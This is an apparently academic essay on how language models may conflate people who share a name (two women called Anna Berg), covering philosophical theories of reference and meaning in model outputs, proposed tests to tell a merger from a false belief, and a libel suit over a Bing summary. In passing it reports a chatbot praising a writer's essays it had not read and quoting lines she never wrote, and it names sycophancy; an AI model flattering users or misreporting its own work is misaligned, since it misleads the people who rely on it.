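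Only Green, among these writers, directly discusses namesakes in the training data. He considers a model trained on text about both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. If both occur often enough, he says, the model's "Aristotle" is ambiguous. In a sentence about the four causes, the name probably refers to the philosopher, and in one about Jackie Onassis, it probably refers to the magnate. In other cases, there may be no fact about which man it refers to.

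This seems right about the name "Anna Berg". But the name is ambiguous in public use whether or not a particular model has merged the women, so we can't use its ambiguity to determine whether the model has merged them.

### What settles which namesake's name it is?

If namesakes have different names that are spelled the same, as Kripke was inclined to think, something has to determine which name a speaker has used. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives the example of someone who notices a weird "racket" in the closet. The "racket" that means a piece of sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. The "racket" that means a loud noise is a different word, which began as an imitation of the sound. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which word she has used.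 If he is right and a model has no intentions, then when it writes "Anna Berg", there may be no fact about which Anna Berg's name it has used.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build their case on examples like this one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that most people would still judge Sita's statement false. If so, what she meant by "bat" depended on her intention, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it the other way.

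They allow an exception for speakers who pass on someone else's words. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know which kind of bat it is, she can report that someone said so, and her "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant. A model could presumably do something similar when it quotes a sports page about Anna Berg, but the merged biography isn't a quotation from anyone.

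Mandelkern and Linzen think we can tell homonyms apart without appealing to intentions. A reviewer asked them whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird when a model produces "Kim won't eat the kiwi". They give three ways to find out:

- **Internal representations.** Earlier research on BERT, a language model, found that its representations of an ambiguous word form separate clusters for the word's different senses.
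- **Probabilities.** If the model means the bird, other birds should be more probable at that point in the sentence.
- **Surrounding text.** The sentences before and after may be about fruit or about birds.

The research on BERT also weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't determine the meaning. The vector is the same when the word enters the network, but later layers change it according to the context, as they did for the two Georgias in Llama-2 7B.

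For the merged model, however, two of the three methods fail where we most need them. If the model has one representation for both women, there are no separate clusters to find. After "Anna Berg", it may give words about laboratories and words about ice rinks similar probabilities, and may produce both in succession. A reader can still use the surrounding text to tell which woman the conversation is about, but not which woman the model referred to.

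Intention doesn't solve this problem for people either. Sita has separate concepts of the two kinds of bat and can intend one of them. A human reader who has merged the two Anna Bergs has no separate concepts to choose between, so he can't intend the chemist rather than the skater. If a name needs such an intention to have a meaning, his "Anna Berg" is meaningless when the context doesn't help. Namesakes are therefore a poor reason to treat a model that has merged the two women differently from a reader who has done the same. To justify treating them differently, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their more general claim that models lack the intentions behind all meaningful language.

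### Do the outputs mean anything at all?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for this claim in two steps. First, sounds and marks get their meaning from conventions, and conventions differ, so something has to connect the speaker to a particular convention. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but only footwear in Canadian English. Second, the speaker's intention makes this connection. The intention need not be conscious. It can be implicit, which means that the speaker has a concept for each word she understands and that her thoughts, made up of these concepts, cause what she says.

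The second step is that models have nothing like this. Sita can tell a visitor which train goes from Jackson Heights to New York University because she remembers facts about the two places. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model remembers nothing about the places, only which pieces of text tend to follow which others. The same kind of network could process images or proteins, and nothing in it marks its input as language. The model is trained to predict the next piece of text, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about text.

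The last inference is weaker than it looks, because a system with a narrow task can still need information about the world to do it well. To predict "Oslo" after text about the chemist's home town, a model must have stored something that depends on where the chemist grew up. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found are also evidence against the claim that models store only sequences of text, since activating an entity's neuron could bring back facts about it without its name. This shows a link between a state tied to one entity and the model's later output, though it doesn't show that the neuron is a concept in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense.

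If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" is not false when a model produces it, because it has no meaning of its own. A user who reads it may still come to believe something false about the chemist. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn true things from such outputs, and presumably people can be misled by them in the same way. An examiner could still ask why the text led readers to combine two women's lives, though it would be wrong to call the mistake the model's belief.

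Stone and Stojnić agree that today's chatbots probably lack the intentions that philosophers usually require. Developers train a chatbot to produce text that scores well on a measure based on human raters' preferences, and nothing guarantees that this measure will consistently favour texts that express some particular claim. The developers' intentions don't determine whom the chatbot refers to either. A bank can design a form letter so that "you" refers to whichever customer opens it, but no developer planned which Anna Berg a chatbot would describe.

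Stone and Stojnić set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots say is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if they have intentions to communicate.
3. They have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, because they think human language already works without it. In their example, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary, who he thinks is in Room 9, her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points to the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse treats Jane at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Dr X's words had a meaning that anyone could work out, even though he meant something else.

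They also point out that critics of chatbots rely on the first claim. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them without having read them and quoted lines she had never written. We can call those quotations fabricated only if we treat the chatbot's words as claims about her essays. An examiner who marks a sentence about Anna Berg as wrong must likewise treat it as a claim about her.

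An opponent can reply that Dr X did intend to communicate something, even if his words expressed something else. Stone and Stojnić answer this with a second example, in which Dr X accidentally sends the nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse carries out a test on a patient, and was not wrong to think the message meant something. But a person still wrote the words and meant something by them, so the example shows that a message can mean something other than what its writer intended, not that words can have meaning without anyone ever having intended something by them. For that, Stone and Stojnić rely on the social conventions of language. These conventions are plausibly enough to give "grew up" or "Tromsø" a meaning, but they don't by themselves settle which of two people called "Anna Berg" the name refers to.

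### One woman in the sentence, two behind it

When the conventions leave a word's meaning or reference open, the conversation often settles it. Koch notes that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and use it with the same reference it had for the user. This lasts only for that conversation, because chatbots generally don't add users' messages to what they have learned. In discussing the word "tall", even Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for outputs that rely on something the user has already said.

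Suppose a user writes, "I'm introducing the chemist Anna Berg at a conference. Where did she grow up?" The merged model replies that Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø. The user's "Anna Berg" refers to the chemist. If the name refers to her in the model's reply too, the reply is a false statement about the chemist alone, even though the information came from texts about the skater and the model stored it with the chemist's patents and doctorate.

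In another conversation, a sports reporter asks the same model about the skater, and it falsely credits her with patents. One merged state can therefore lead to false statements about either woman, depending on who is asking. An examiner who reads only the first conversation will be right that the model's sentence about the chemist is false, but would be wrong to infer that the model has a false belief about her alone.

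Conversely, a model that keeps the women entirely separate may produce the sentence "Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø", drawing only on what it has learned about the skater. Readers can't tell from the sentence which woman it is about, even though the model's internal state doesn't mix the two.

Most of the dispute about reference therefore concerns the sentences a model produces. To tell whether the model has merged two people or things, we also need to know what, if anything, its internal state is about.

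### Files and newly invented names

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever tried to answer this question for AI systems in general in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They think existing theories of reference focus too much on humans. Koch describes their method, "anthropocentric abstraction", as taking a theory made for people and removing whatever is specific to people. His own version of Evans's theory does this by replacing beliefs with stored data.

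Cappelen and Dever use mental files to explain how the output of SmartCredit, an imaginary credit-scoring system, could be about a particular applicant. They start from Recanati's theory that a file is about the object that supplies its information, through a relation such as seeing that object or hearing about it. A file in this sense doesn't require consciousness, so a machine might have one if it stands in a suitable relation to a person and uses the information it receives.

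The idea is easier to apply to a credit system than to a language model. A lender normally has an application for each customer, which identifies the person whose data the system is processing. A language model has no such forms, and its facts about the chemist are spread over its weights. We could still call whatever leads it to combine those facts a file, as Clarke does for people. The model that merges the two women would then have one file with information from both. On Recanati's view such a file refers to neither woman, and on Evans's it refers to the dominant source if there is one. Whom a merged file is about is therefore as open a question for machines as it is for people.

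Names that a model invents are a different test, because they have no history in the training data. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald discuss them in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They begin with *bibliotechnism*, their name for the view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written without meaning anything itself. This view can explain a lot, since even a new sentence may get its meaning from the human texts that the model learned from.

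But suppose a user gives a model a report about an unnamed witness and asks it to make up a name for her. The model calls her "Vessla" and then writes that Vessla left before the police arrived. The name now seems to refer to the witness, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training texts, because no human had used it for her before. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. One solution is that the model has attitudes of its own, such as an intention to use the new name for that person.

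A defender of bibliotechnism might say that the user gave the name its reference by asking for a name and accepting it. This is plausible for Vessla, since the report already picks out one witness. It would be less plausible if a model introduced a name without being asked and used it consistently before anyone had read the text.

Suppose a user asks the merged model to invent a nickname for Anna Berg, without saying which one. It suggests "Isdronningen", the ice queen, and writes that Isdronningen patented three catalysts. Chemists and sports reporters have never used this nickname, so we can't use their practices to determine whom it refers to. If it refers to anyone, that must depend on the user or on the model's own state. If the user has only read the merged biography, he can't settle it either, and we face the earlier problem again without any public usage to resolve it.

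### Beliefs without looking inside

Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can easily say that models have attitudes, because they only ask whether attributing beliefs explains a system's behaviour well. Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The program contained no such rule, but the description was still useful because it let an opponent predict how the program would play. On this view, a model could believe something about the chemist without being conscious or especially intelligent.

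Interpretationism is in some ways well suited to diagnosing a merger. We could say that the merged model takes the chemist to be the skater even if no part of the model represents this claim. Unnsteinsson says the same of people who confuse twins. Saying this would explain why the model credits the chemist with the skater's title and the skater with the chemist's patents.

Interpretationism also requires that a model's beliefs explain its answers well, and some models may not meet this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers. If a model says the chemist grew up in Oslo half the time and in Tromsø the other half, neither belief explains its answers well. An interpretationist could then say that the model has no belief about where she grew up, although it might still have settled beliefs about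 her patents.

The main rival view, representationalism, holds that a believer needs internal states that represent the world and guide its actions. Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this in 1981, when he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person but only be looking up answers. If the machine has no beliefs, then having beliefs must depend on more than behaviour.

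In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models' internal states meet important conditions set by each of several theories of what makes a state represent something. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

Even if models do have representations, the theories that Goldstein and Levinstein consider don't give the merged one a single referent:

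- On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. The merged state carries information about both women.
- On causal theories, what matters is what brings the state about. Texts about either woman can do so.
- On structural theories, a representation resembles its object in the way its parts are related, as a map does. A merged life story matches neither woman's life as a whole.
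- Teleosemantic theories appeal to a state's function. Training shaped this one to predict texts about both women, and so gave it no clear function of tracking either one alone.

A representationalist can accept this result, because merging two people means having a state that mixes them. But sharing a part isn't enough for a merger. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, but it would be strange to conclude that the model takes the city for a football club if its answers never confuse the two. Whether the model has merged them depends on how it uses the shared part when it combines facts.

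### Can the same behaviour support both diagnoses?

An interpretationist often can't tell from a few statements whether a model has a false belief about one person or has merged two people. For example, "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" could express one false belief about the chemist, or the model may have merged her with the skater. But for interpretationists, the right attribution must also fit what the model would say in other circumstances, so we need to ask it more questions before choosing between the two explanations.

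The beliefs an interpreter attributes to the model also depend on what the interpreter knows. Someone who has never heard of the skater will see seven true and five false statements about a chemist, but someone who knows about both women can explain all five errors by a single mistake, the belief that the chemist is the skater. Interpretationists usually prefer attributions that make a system as reasonable as its behaviour allows, which favours the single mistake. It would be odd if the model's beliefs changed when the interpreter learned about the skater, so the standard should be an interpreter who knows all the relevant facts about the world.

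Even that interpreter can find two interpretations equally good, with no further question that would decide between them. Suppose a third model was trained on neither the chemist's texts nor the skater's. It has read about Anna Berg only in articles by one journalist, who confused the two women and wrote about a chemist with a skating title. These articles contain all twelve statements about her. The model repeats them and answers every other question about Anna Berg exactly as the first, merged model does.

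The first and third models now behave the same way, but the first was trained on true texts about two women and combined them, while the third was trained on false texts about one supposed woman and believed them, if models believe anything. If the journalist was writing about the chemist and had picked up the skating facts by mistake, then the journalist merged the two women, and the third model has five false beliefs about the chemist, like someone who has read a careless reference entry. If the journalist's "Anna Berg" did not refer to any one person, the third model may have inherited a merged name without merging anything itself.

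An interpretationist who counts only behaviour must attribute the same beliefs to both models. Green holds that when several ways of attributing attitudes account for an agent's behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. On that view, "it has merged two women" and "it has false beliefs about the chemist" would be equally good descriptions of either model. Other interpretationists give causes a larger role. Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter must work out what a speaker's beliefs are about partly from what causes them. On his approach, the difference between the two sets of training texts could determine which description is correct for each model.

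The two models might also be alike inside. Each could have a single representation of Anna Berg that brings up the same twelve facts, so a representationalist who considers only their internal structure would also have to treat them alike. To tell the models apart, we would need to know which texts each learned from and whom those texts were about.

This difference is useful to developers, even if users would never notice it. Developers can trace the third model's errors to a journalist's articles and correct or remove those articles before training again. If they searched the first model's training data for a false statement about Anna Berg, they would find none.

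## Which questions would tell a merger from a false belief?

Nobody seems to have published a test for whether a language model has merged two people or has false beliefs about one. The five tests below draw on related research and on theories of reference and confusion. Only one of them, rewording the question, is an established procedure for language models. The other four follow from the theories, though some also borrow from published experiments.

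Suppose the examiner knows there are two Anna Bergs, has accurate information about both, and can ask the model as many questions as needed. The examiner starts with the sentence "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø."

### Reword the question and repeat it

The examiner asks for the chemist's home town in many different wordings, each in a new conversation. If the model nearly always answers "Oslo" and only one wording produces "Tromsø", the original sentence was a slip and needs no further diagnosis.

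People make slips like this too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) point out in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people who miss the error later show that they know the right name. Song and Schwarz found in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* that people gave fewer wrong answers when the question appeared in a hard-to-read font, although the font can't have changed what they believed about Moses.

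The Moses illusion also occurs with namesakes. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes questions like one about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first stepped onto the moon. People usually accepted such questions, about as often as they accepted the Moses question, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician who had never been there. They had not merged him with the astronaut Neil Armstrong, so a single wrong answer that fits a namesake is poor evidence of a merger.

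*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked models in which year the astronaut Louis Armstrong walked on the Moon, and in which country Martin Luther King started the Reformation. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) varied how close the wrong word was to the right one. It asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Vicuna which comic strip features Snoopy, but called him a cat in one version and a mouse in another. People notice the mouse more easily, because a mouse is less like a dog. A model that answers "1969" to the question about Louis Armstrong may simply have overlooked the wrong first name, as people do.

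Kim and colleagues named one of their categories, *semantic illusion*, after this effect. A confident wrong answer is a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under at least one other wording, instruction or decoding setting (which controls how randomly the model picks its words). It is a *confabulation* if the model is confidently wrong every time. If the model is never right but admits uncertainty at least once, they count the answer as neither.

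They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with general-knowledge questions. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. They then invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of semantic illusions barely changed, but confabulations fell to 4%, and the model admitted uncertainty in 32% of cases. An examiner should therefore include this invitation, because without it many uncertain answers would look like settled beliefs. About ten paraphrases are usually enough, since the labels they produced mostly agreed with those from a full set of 30.

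When testing for a merger, however, one right answer is not enough to call an error a slip. For half of each model's semantic illusions, Gemma answered correctly on no more than about 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama on no more than 13%. A model that has merged the two women may have stored both "Oslo" and "Tromsø" under one name. A wording that mentions the laboratory might bring out "Oslo" and another might bring out "Tromsø", and this would count as a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' rule. The examiner should record how often each answer appears, and should hesitate to call the error a slip if the skater's coach and knee injury also keep turning up.

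If the model says "Tromsø" every time, the examiner can rule out a slip but can't tell a merger from a false belief. Either would produce that answer consistently, and the term "confabulation" covers both.

### Compare the errors with the namesake's life

If the model has merged the two women, many of its false statements about the chemist should be true of the skater. But some of those statements would also be true of many other people, since thousands of Norwegians grew up in Tromsø and nearly every competitive skater has had a coach. The examiner therefore also checks the statements against people who resemble the skater but have different names, such as other retired Norwegian figure skaters.

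Suppose further questions bring the number of false statements about the chemist to ten. Eight of them are true of the skater, but on average only one is true of a comparison skater. Chance would explain about one of the eight matches, so the other seven need another explanation.

If each statement had an independent one-in-ten chance of fitting the skater, at least eight would fit her by luck about once in 2.7 million cases. This figure exaggerates the evidence because the statements are not independent. A woman who won a national title almost certainly had a coach, so one match makes another more likely. A safer method is to count the matches for, say, 99 comparison skaters. If none of them has eight or more, the skater called Anna Berg ranks first out of a hundred, which would happen about one time in a hundred if her name made no difference.

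If the model only has ordinary false beliefs about the chemist, its errors should be true of the skater about as often as they are true of the comparison skaters.

The examiner has to choose the namesake before looking at the errors, or allow for how many namesakes they checked. Someone who searches thousands of people called David Smith will find one who by chance fits several false statements. A low score doesn't rule out a merger, because the model may have mixed the chemist with a third Anna Berg the examiner has never heard of.

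Even eight matches out of ten do not prove that the model merged the two people, because it may have learned someone else's mistake, like a student who credits Peano with Dedekind's discovery. An author may have copied all eight facts from a profile of the skater into an article about the chemist, and the model may have learned them from that article. The comparison can show whose life the facts came from, but not whether the model or the author confused the two people.

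The examiner can also reverse the test by collecting the model's false statements about the skater and checking whether they are true of the chemist. The copied article would lead the model to credit the chemist with a skating title but not the skater with any patents, whereas a merger should cause errors in both directions. But a model that learned only from the confused journalist's articles also makes errors in both directions, so this test can't distinguish it from a model that merged the two people.

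Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) describe the closest published test to this one in *Phantom Merge*. They studied agents, which are models that search, compare options and act for a user. Once an agent had chosen a product or a customer record, they checked each claim it made about that item against the information it had found. They called a claim a "cross-entity misattribution" if the information supported it for another item but not for the chosen one. They found that these errors could occur even when the agent completed its task correctly.

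Their method has an advantage over any test of stored knowledge, because they had a record of everything the agent had read and which item each piece concerned. But it tests how a model handles information it has just looked up, not what it learned in training. Their definition also doesn't account for coincidence. Two phone plans may well have the same monthly price, so a made-up price for one can match the other's.

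### Ask how many people there are

The examiner can also ask the model how many people called Anna Berg it can identify and who they are. The examiner then repeats all the earlier questions twice, once about "the chemist Anna Berg" and once about "the figure skater Anna Berg".

A model that has merged the women should describe one person, with the same home town, coach and patents, whether it is asked about the chemist or the skater. A model that has false beliefs only about the chemist should repeat its errors when asked about her. It should answer questions about the skater correctly if its training data covered her, and otherwise respond that it has no information about her.

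The number the model gives is the weaker part of this test. Knowing that other people share a name is different from knowing anything about them. The psychologist John Anderson knew both. In *Memory for information about individuals* (1977), he remarked that he knew of at least six John Andersons and never confused them. A model could infer that there are several Anna Bergs because the first name and surname are both common, without keeping its information about them separate. The question may also prompt the model to look for more than one Anna Berg. What someone says about identity also need not match how they combine facts, as Unnsteinsson's account of confusion allows.

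The model's answers about each description are better evidence, but the description gives the model a clue. A model asked about "the figure skater" can guess that she had a coach and an injury without having learned anything about her. The examiner should ask mainly about facts that a profession doesn't reveal, such as a home town, a birth year or the names of siblings.

A model may also give the same answers under both descriptions because it knows of only one Anna Berg and assumes the user means her. To check for this, the examiner can ask about "the cellist Anna Berg", who doesn't exist. If the model says that the cellist grew up in Tromsø and holds patents, it is ignoring the descriptions, and its answers about the skater are weak evidence of a merger. If it invents a new life for the cellist, it is probably guessing from the description. Comparing answers under the two descriptions works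 best with a model that says it knows of no such cellist.

Researchers face a similar decision when they turn a model's knowledge into a database. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), human judges decided whether entries taken from a model concerned the same thing. They confirmed that two entries called "Brother Jack" belonged to different entities. They also found a false merge between GSettings and dconf, two pieces of Linux software that work closely together. Those names are nothing alike, so an examiner who compares only things with the same name could miss a merger. But the judges assessed the finished database, and the software that builds it can create a merger that the model did not have or remove one that it did.

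### Deny one fact, then deny the identity

This test uses two separate conversations. In one, the examiner tells the model that the chemist Anna Berg did not grow up in Tromsø. In the other, the examiner tells it that the chemist and the skater are two different women. The examiner then repeats the questions about the chemist in each conversation and notes which answers have changed.

If the model has a false belief about the chemist alone, telling it that she didn't grow up in Tromsø should change the home town it gives for her and whatever it inferred from that. Telling it that the skater is someone else should change nothing, because the mistake never depended on the skater, and the model should still answer that the chemist grew up in Tromsø.

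By contrast, a model that has merged the women should still attribute the skater's title, coach and knee injury to the chemist if the examiner denies only the home town. It should stop attributing all three to her at once if the examiner says the women are different people.

How well the model then sorts the facts may show whether it had one merged file or two linked ones, because a merged file contains little information about which person a home town or a sister's name belongs to.

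John Anderson and R. Hastie found a comparable difference in people in 1974, in an experiment Anderson later described. Participants memorised sentences about James Bartlett (for example, that he rescued a kitten) and about "the lawyer" (for example, that the lawyer caused an accident). They also learned that James Bartlett was the lawyer, in one condition before memorising the other sentences and in the other only afterwards. They then judged as quickly as possible whether statements were true. Some were sentences they had memorised. Others, such as "James Bartlett caused the accident", they could only infer by combining a fact about the lawyer with the fact that Bartlett was the lawyer.

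When participants knew from the start that James Bartlett was the lawyer, they judged memorised and inferred statements about equally fast. When they found out only later, they took almost twice as long to confirm an inferred statement about "the lawyer" as a memorised one, but showed no such delay for inferred statements about "James Bartlett". Anderson's explanation is that participants who knew early stored all the facts in one place. Those who found out later had already stored two sets, so they added a note that the two men were the same, and following it took extra time. He thought they also attached the name directly to the lawyer's set of facts, which would explain why inferred statements using the name were no slower.

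The participants' memory for the original wording fits this explanation and is even more useful for testing a model. In Anderson's experiment, when people knew from the start that James Bartlett was the lawyer, they assigned facts to the wrong label ("James Bartlett" or "the lawyer") 68% as often as they recalled them correctly. When they learned this late, the figure was only 7%. Combining the facts in one place had apparently made them harder to separate.

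Anderson's own replications in 1977 only partly succeeded. The original study had shown participants a portrait of each person. Without the portraits, even people who knew the identity from the start were about 0.7 seconds slower on inferred statements, and the difference in mix-ups shrank to 52% against 34%. Bringing the portraits back roughly halved the delay. The result was clear again when he replaced the names and professions with labels like "the smart Russian" and "the tall lawyer", after participants had learned all four words together as a description of one portrait. The delay was then about 0.09 seconds with early knowledge and 0.36 seconds with late knowledge, and the mix-up rates were 47% and 8%, respectively. Anderson concluded that it is hard to get people to treat two labels as one person.

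The difference also faded with practice. Anderson's *The Processing of Referring Expressions within a Semantic Network* reports that people who had learned the identity late initially took about 2.6 seconds on inferred statements and about 2.0 on memorised ones. This gap disappeared over four rounds of questions. Anderson suggests that each question prompted people to copy a fact from one set to the other. Testing people can therefore turn linked files into something close to a merged file. An examiner should similarly put each question to a model in a new conversation, because its earlier answers would otherwise remain part of the text it responds to.

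Two differences limit the comparison with models. Anderson and Hastie's participants had correctly learned that the name and the description belonged to one man, so the experiment shows how to detect facts stored together, not how to detect a mistaken merger. A model's response times also depend mostly on the hardware and the length of the text, so an examiner would have to rely on sorting errors instead.

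Even good sorting would not prove that a model had two files, because people can remember which label they read even when they know that both labels belong to one person. Anderson describes an earlier experiment in which people read sentences such as one calling the first president of the United States a bad husband. When they later had to pick out the exact sentence, they chose correctly 65.2% of the time and chose the version with George Washington's name only 21.4% of the time, although they presumably knew that he was the first president.

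A model might also divide the facts only because the user has told it that there are two women. The examiner can check this by falsely telling the model, in another conversation, that the chemist Anna Berg and the textbook author Anna Berg are two people. They are the same woman, and the model's information about her comes from texts about her alone. If the model divides her life as readily as it separated the chemist from the skater, it is only following the user.

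### Teach a new fact under one description

The examiner can teach the model a made-up detail that neither description suggests, for instance that the chemist Anna Berg has a sister called Ragnhild, and then ask about the skater's siblings. The model should name Ragnhild if it has merged the two women, but not if it only has false beliefs about the chemist.

*Knowledge editing* teaches a model a new fact, usually by changing its weights directly. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) drew up 5,000 such edits and worked out what else should change after each one. In one example, the musician Prince gets a new sibling. The model should then also name this sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson" or about the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, but its answer about his mother should stay the same. If a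 model has merged the two women, "the skater Anna Berg" should work like another name for the chemist, so after an edit that gives the chemist a new sister, the model should also name that sister when asked about the skater.

Models often fail to use an edited fact in questions where it applies. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects, using three editing methods. With two of them, SUIT and AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer every time the question used another name for the same subject. With the third, MEMIT, it did so only 13% of the time. When the question used an indirect description, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", the model never gave the new answer with any of the three methods.

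One reason is that such questions need two steps, because the model has to work out that the founder is Prince and then recall his new sibling. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worst on two-step questions, and that performance falls further as the number of steps grows. So if the model doesn't mention Ragnhild when the examiner asks about the skater, that is weak evidence that it distinguishes the women.

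Finding Ragnhild in answers about the other woman can mislead too. If a name works as a lookup key, an edit may attach Ragnhild to the name "Anna Berg", so that she shows up for both women even if the model had kept them apart. Edits also damage unrelated facts. In the SUIT experiment, the models correctly answered only 60%, 50% and 22% of questions about unrelated facts after editing with AlphaEdit, SUIT and MEMIT respectively. An examiner who used editing to deny a fact could mistake this damage for evidence of a merger.

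For these reasons, the examiner should also try the same method on cases where the answer is known. A new fact about Prince should also appear under "Prince Roger Nelson", but a new fact about Georgia the country should not appear under Georgia the US state. If the method passes both checks, its result for the two Anna Bergs is more credible.

The other way to teach the model is to tell it about Ragnhild in the conversation. Cohen and colleagues found that putting new facts in the prompt worked better on their benchmark than changing the weights. But with the fact in the prompt, the model may apply it to the skater only because she has the same name. To measure this, the examiner can invent two women called Mari Dahlvik, a dentist and a pilot, introduce both in the conversation, and tell the model that the dentist has a sister. If the model also gives the pilot that sister, it tends to carry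 facts over between people who share a name, and the test is weak evidence of what it learned about Anna Berg.

### Keeping the user's influence out

Some mix-ups result from ambiguous questions. "Tell me about Anna Berg" doesn't specify which woman the user means, and a model with information about both might include facts about each to cover both possibilities. Presenting them as one person would still be an error, but the error might come from how the model handles an unclear request. The twelve statements are therefore weaker evidence than the sentence "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø", which specifies which woman it is about. After the first open request, every question should include a description.

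A description that suggests an answer can cause a different problem. If a user asks whether a knee injury ended the chemist Anna Berg's skating career, a model might say yes to please the user. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which classifies the errors of generative AI, lists the conflation of facts separately from sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree, although the two can look the same in a transcript.

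A user's words can lead a model to make a claim that looks like a merger. The shopping agents that Zhu and colleagues studied sometimes used facts about the wrong product, but they also sometimes reported something the user had asked for as a feature of the product they had chosen. Depending on the model, this second error accounted for between 63% and 96% of the unsupported claims that Zhu and colleagues counted as phantom merges in shopping. Similarly, if a user mentions skating while asking about a chemist, a model that had never confused her with a skater could say that the chemist skates. The examiner should therefore finish the open questions about the chemist before mentioning the skater, and ask any questions that mention the skater in a new conversation.

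A chatbot that accepts that there are two Anna Bergs may merge them again in the next conversation, because it will generally start with the same weights as before. Its acceptance shows how it uses new information, not that it has stopped merging them. This is convenient for testing. The examiner can tell the chatbot in one conversation that the home town is wrong, and in another that there are two women, without either correction affecting the other. That wouldn't work with a person, who can't forget the first correction before hearing the second.

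The table sets out what each test should find.

| Test | Origin | If the model has merged the women | If it has false beliefs only about the chemist | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword and repeat | Published by Kim and colleagues | "Tromsø" persists, or alternates with "Oslo" | "Tromsø" persists | A merger that sometimes yields "Oslo" looks like a slip |
| Compare errors with the namesake's life | Derived from the theories; Zhu and colleagues check looked-up facts in a similar way | Errors about each woman often fit the other | Errors fit the skater about as often as comparison skaters | An author may have copied the skater's facts into a text about the chemist |
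| Count the people, then add descriptions | Derived from the theories | One woman, with the same answers under both descriptions | Errors appear only under "the chemist" | The model may know one Anna Berg and assume the user means her |
| Deny one fact, then the identity | Derived from the theories | Denying the identity removes all the skating facts from the chemist | Denying the identity changes nothing, and "Tromsø" remains | The model may divide any life in two if the user says so |
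| Teach a new fact | Derived from the theories, with methods from Cohen and colleagues | The chemist's new sister also becomes the skater's | The new sister stays with the chemist | Edits can fail to spread, or spread through the shared name alone |

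## How often do language models merge people or things that share a name?

Nobody seems to have run tests like these on a large set of namesakes, so there is no reliable figure for how often models merge two people. The evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, an experiment in which models wrote biographies, and a database that researchers built from a model's answers. It leaves little doubt that language models mix up people who share a name, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model had merged them before anyone asked.

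### Lawsuits and complaints

In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor, sued Microsoft over what its search engine Bing displayed about him. According to *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Bing's AI-written summary for one search combined facts about him with facts about another man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who has a conviction for attempting to join the Taliban soon after the attacks of September 2001. It linked the two sets of facts with the words "However, Battle was sentenced", so a reader would think they were about the same man.

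This looks like a merger. Bing is very unlikely to have guessed the conviction, since it is a fact about the other Battle. It probably didn't copy the mistake either, because the blogger knew of no website that connected the two men. But he could confirm only that the summary appeared "at least sometimes", so it may have been an occasional error. The summary also drew on other sites, so the model may have mixed up two pages while processing them, and might have kept the men apart if asked about each one without a search.

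No court has looked into this. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service. US law protects websites from liability for content that others provide, but the blog The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that this would protect Microsoft. Each half of the summary was accurate, and the libel came from combining them, which Bing did itself.

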